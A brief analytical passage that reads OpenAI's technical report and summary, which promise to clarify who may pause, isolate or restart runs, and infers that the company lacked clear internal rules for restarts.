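OpenAI's plans suggest that it lacked clear internal rules, at least for the restarts, though the other companies may have had clear rules they did not publish. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying other affected organizations and approving restoration. In its summary of the same day, it promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It would have less need to promise clear rules if it already had them. It lists stopping and restarting together without saying whether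 the same people should have the power to do both.
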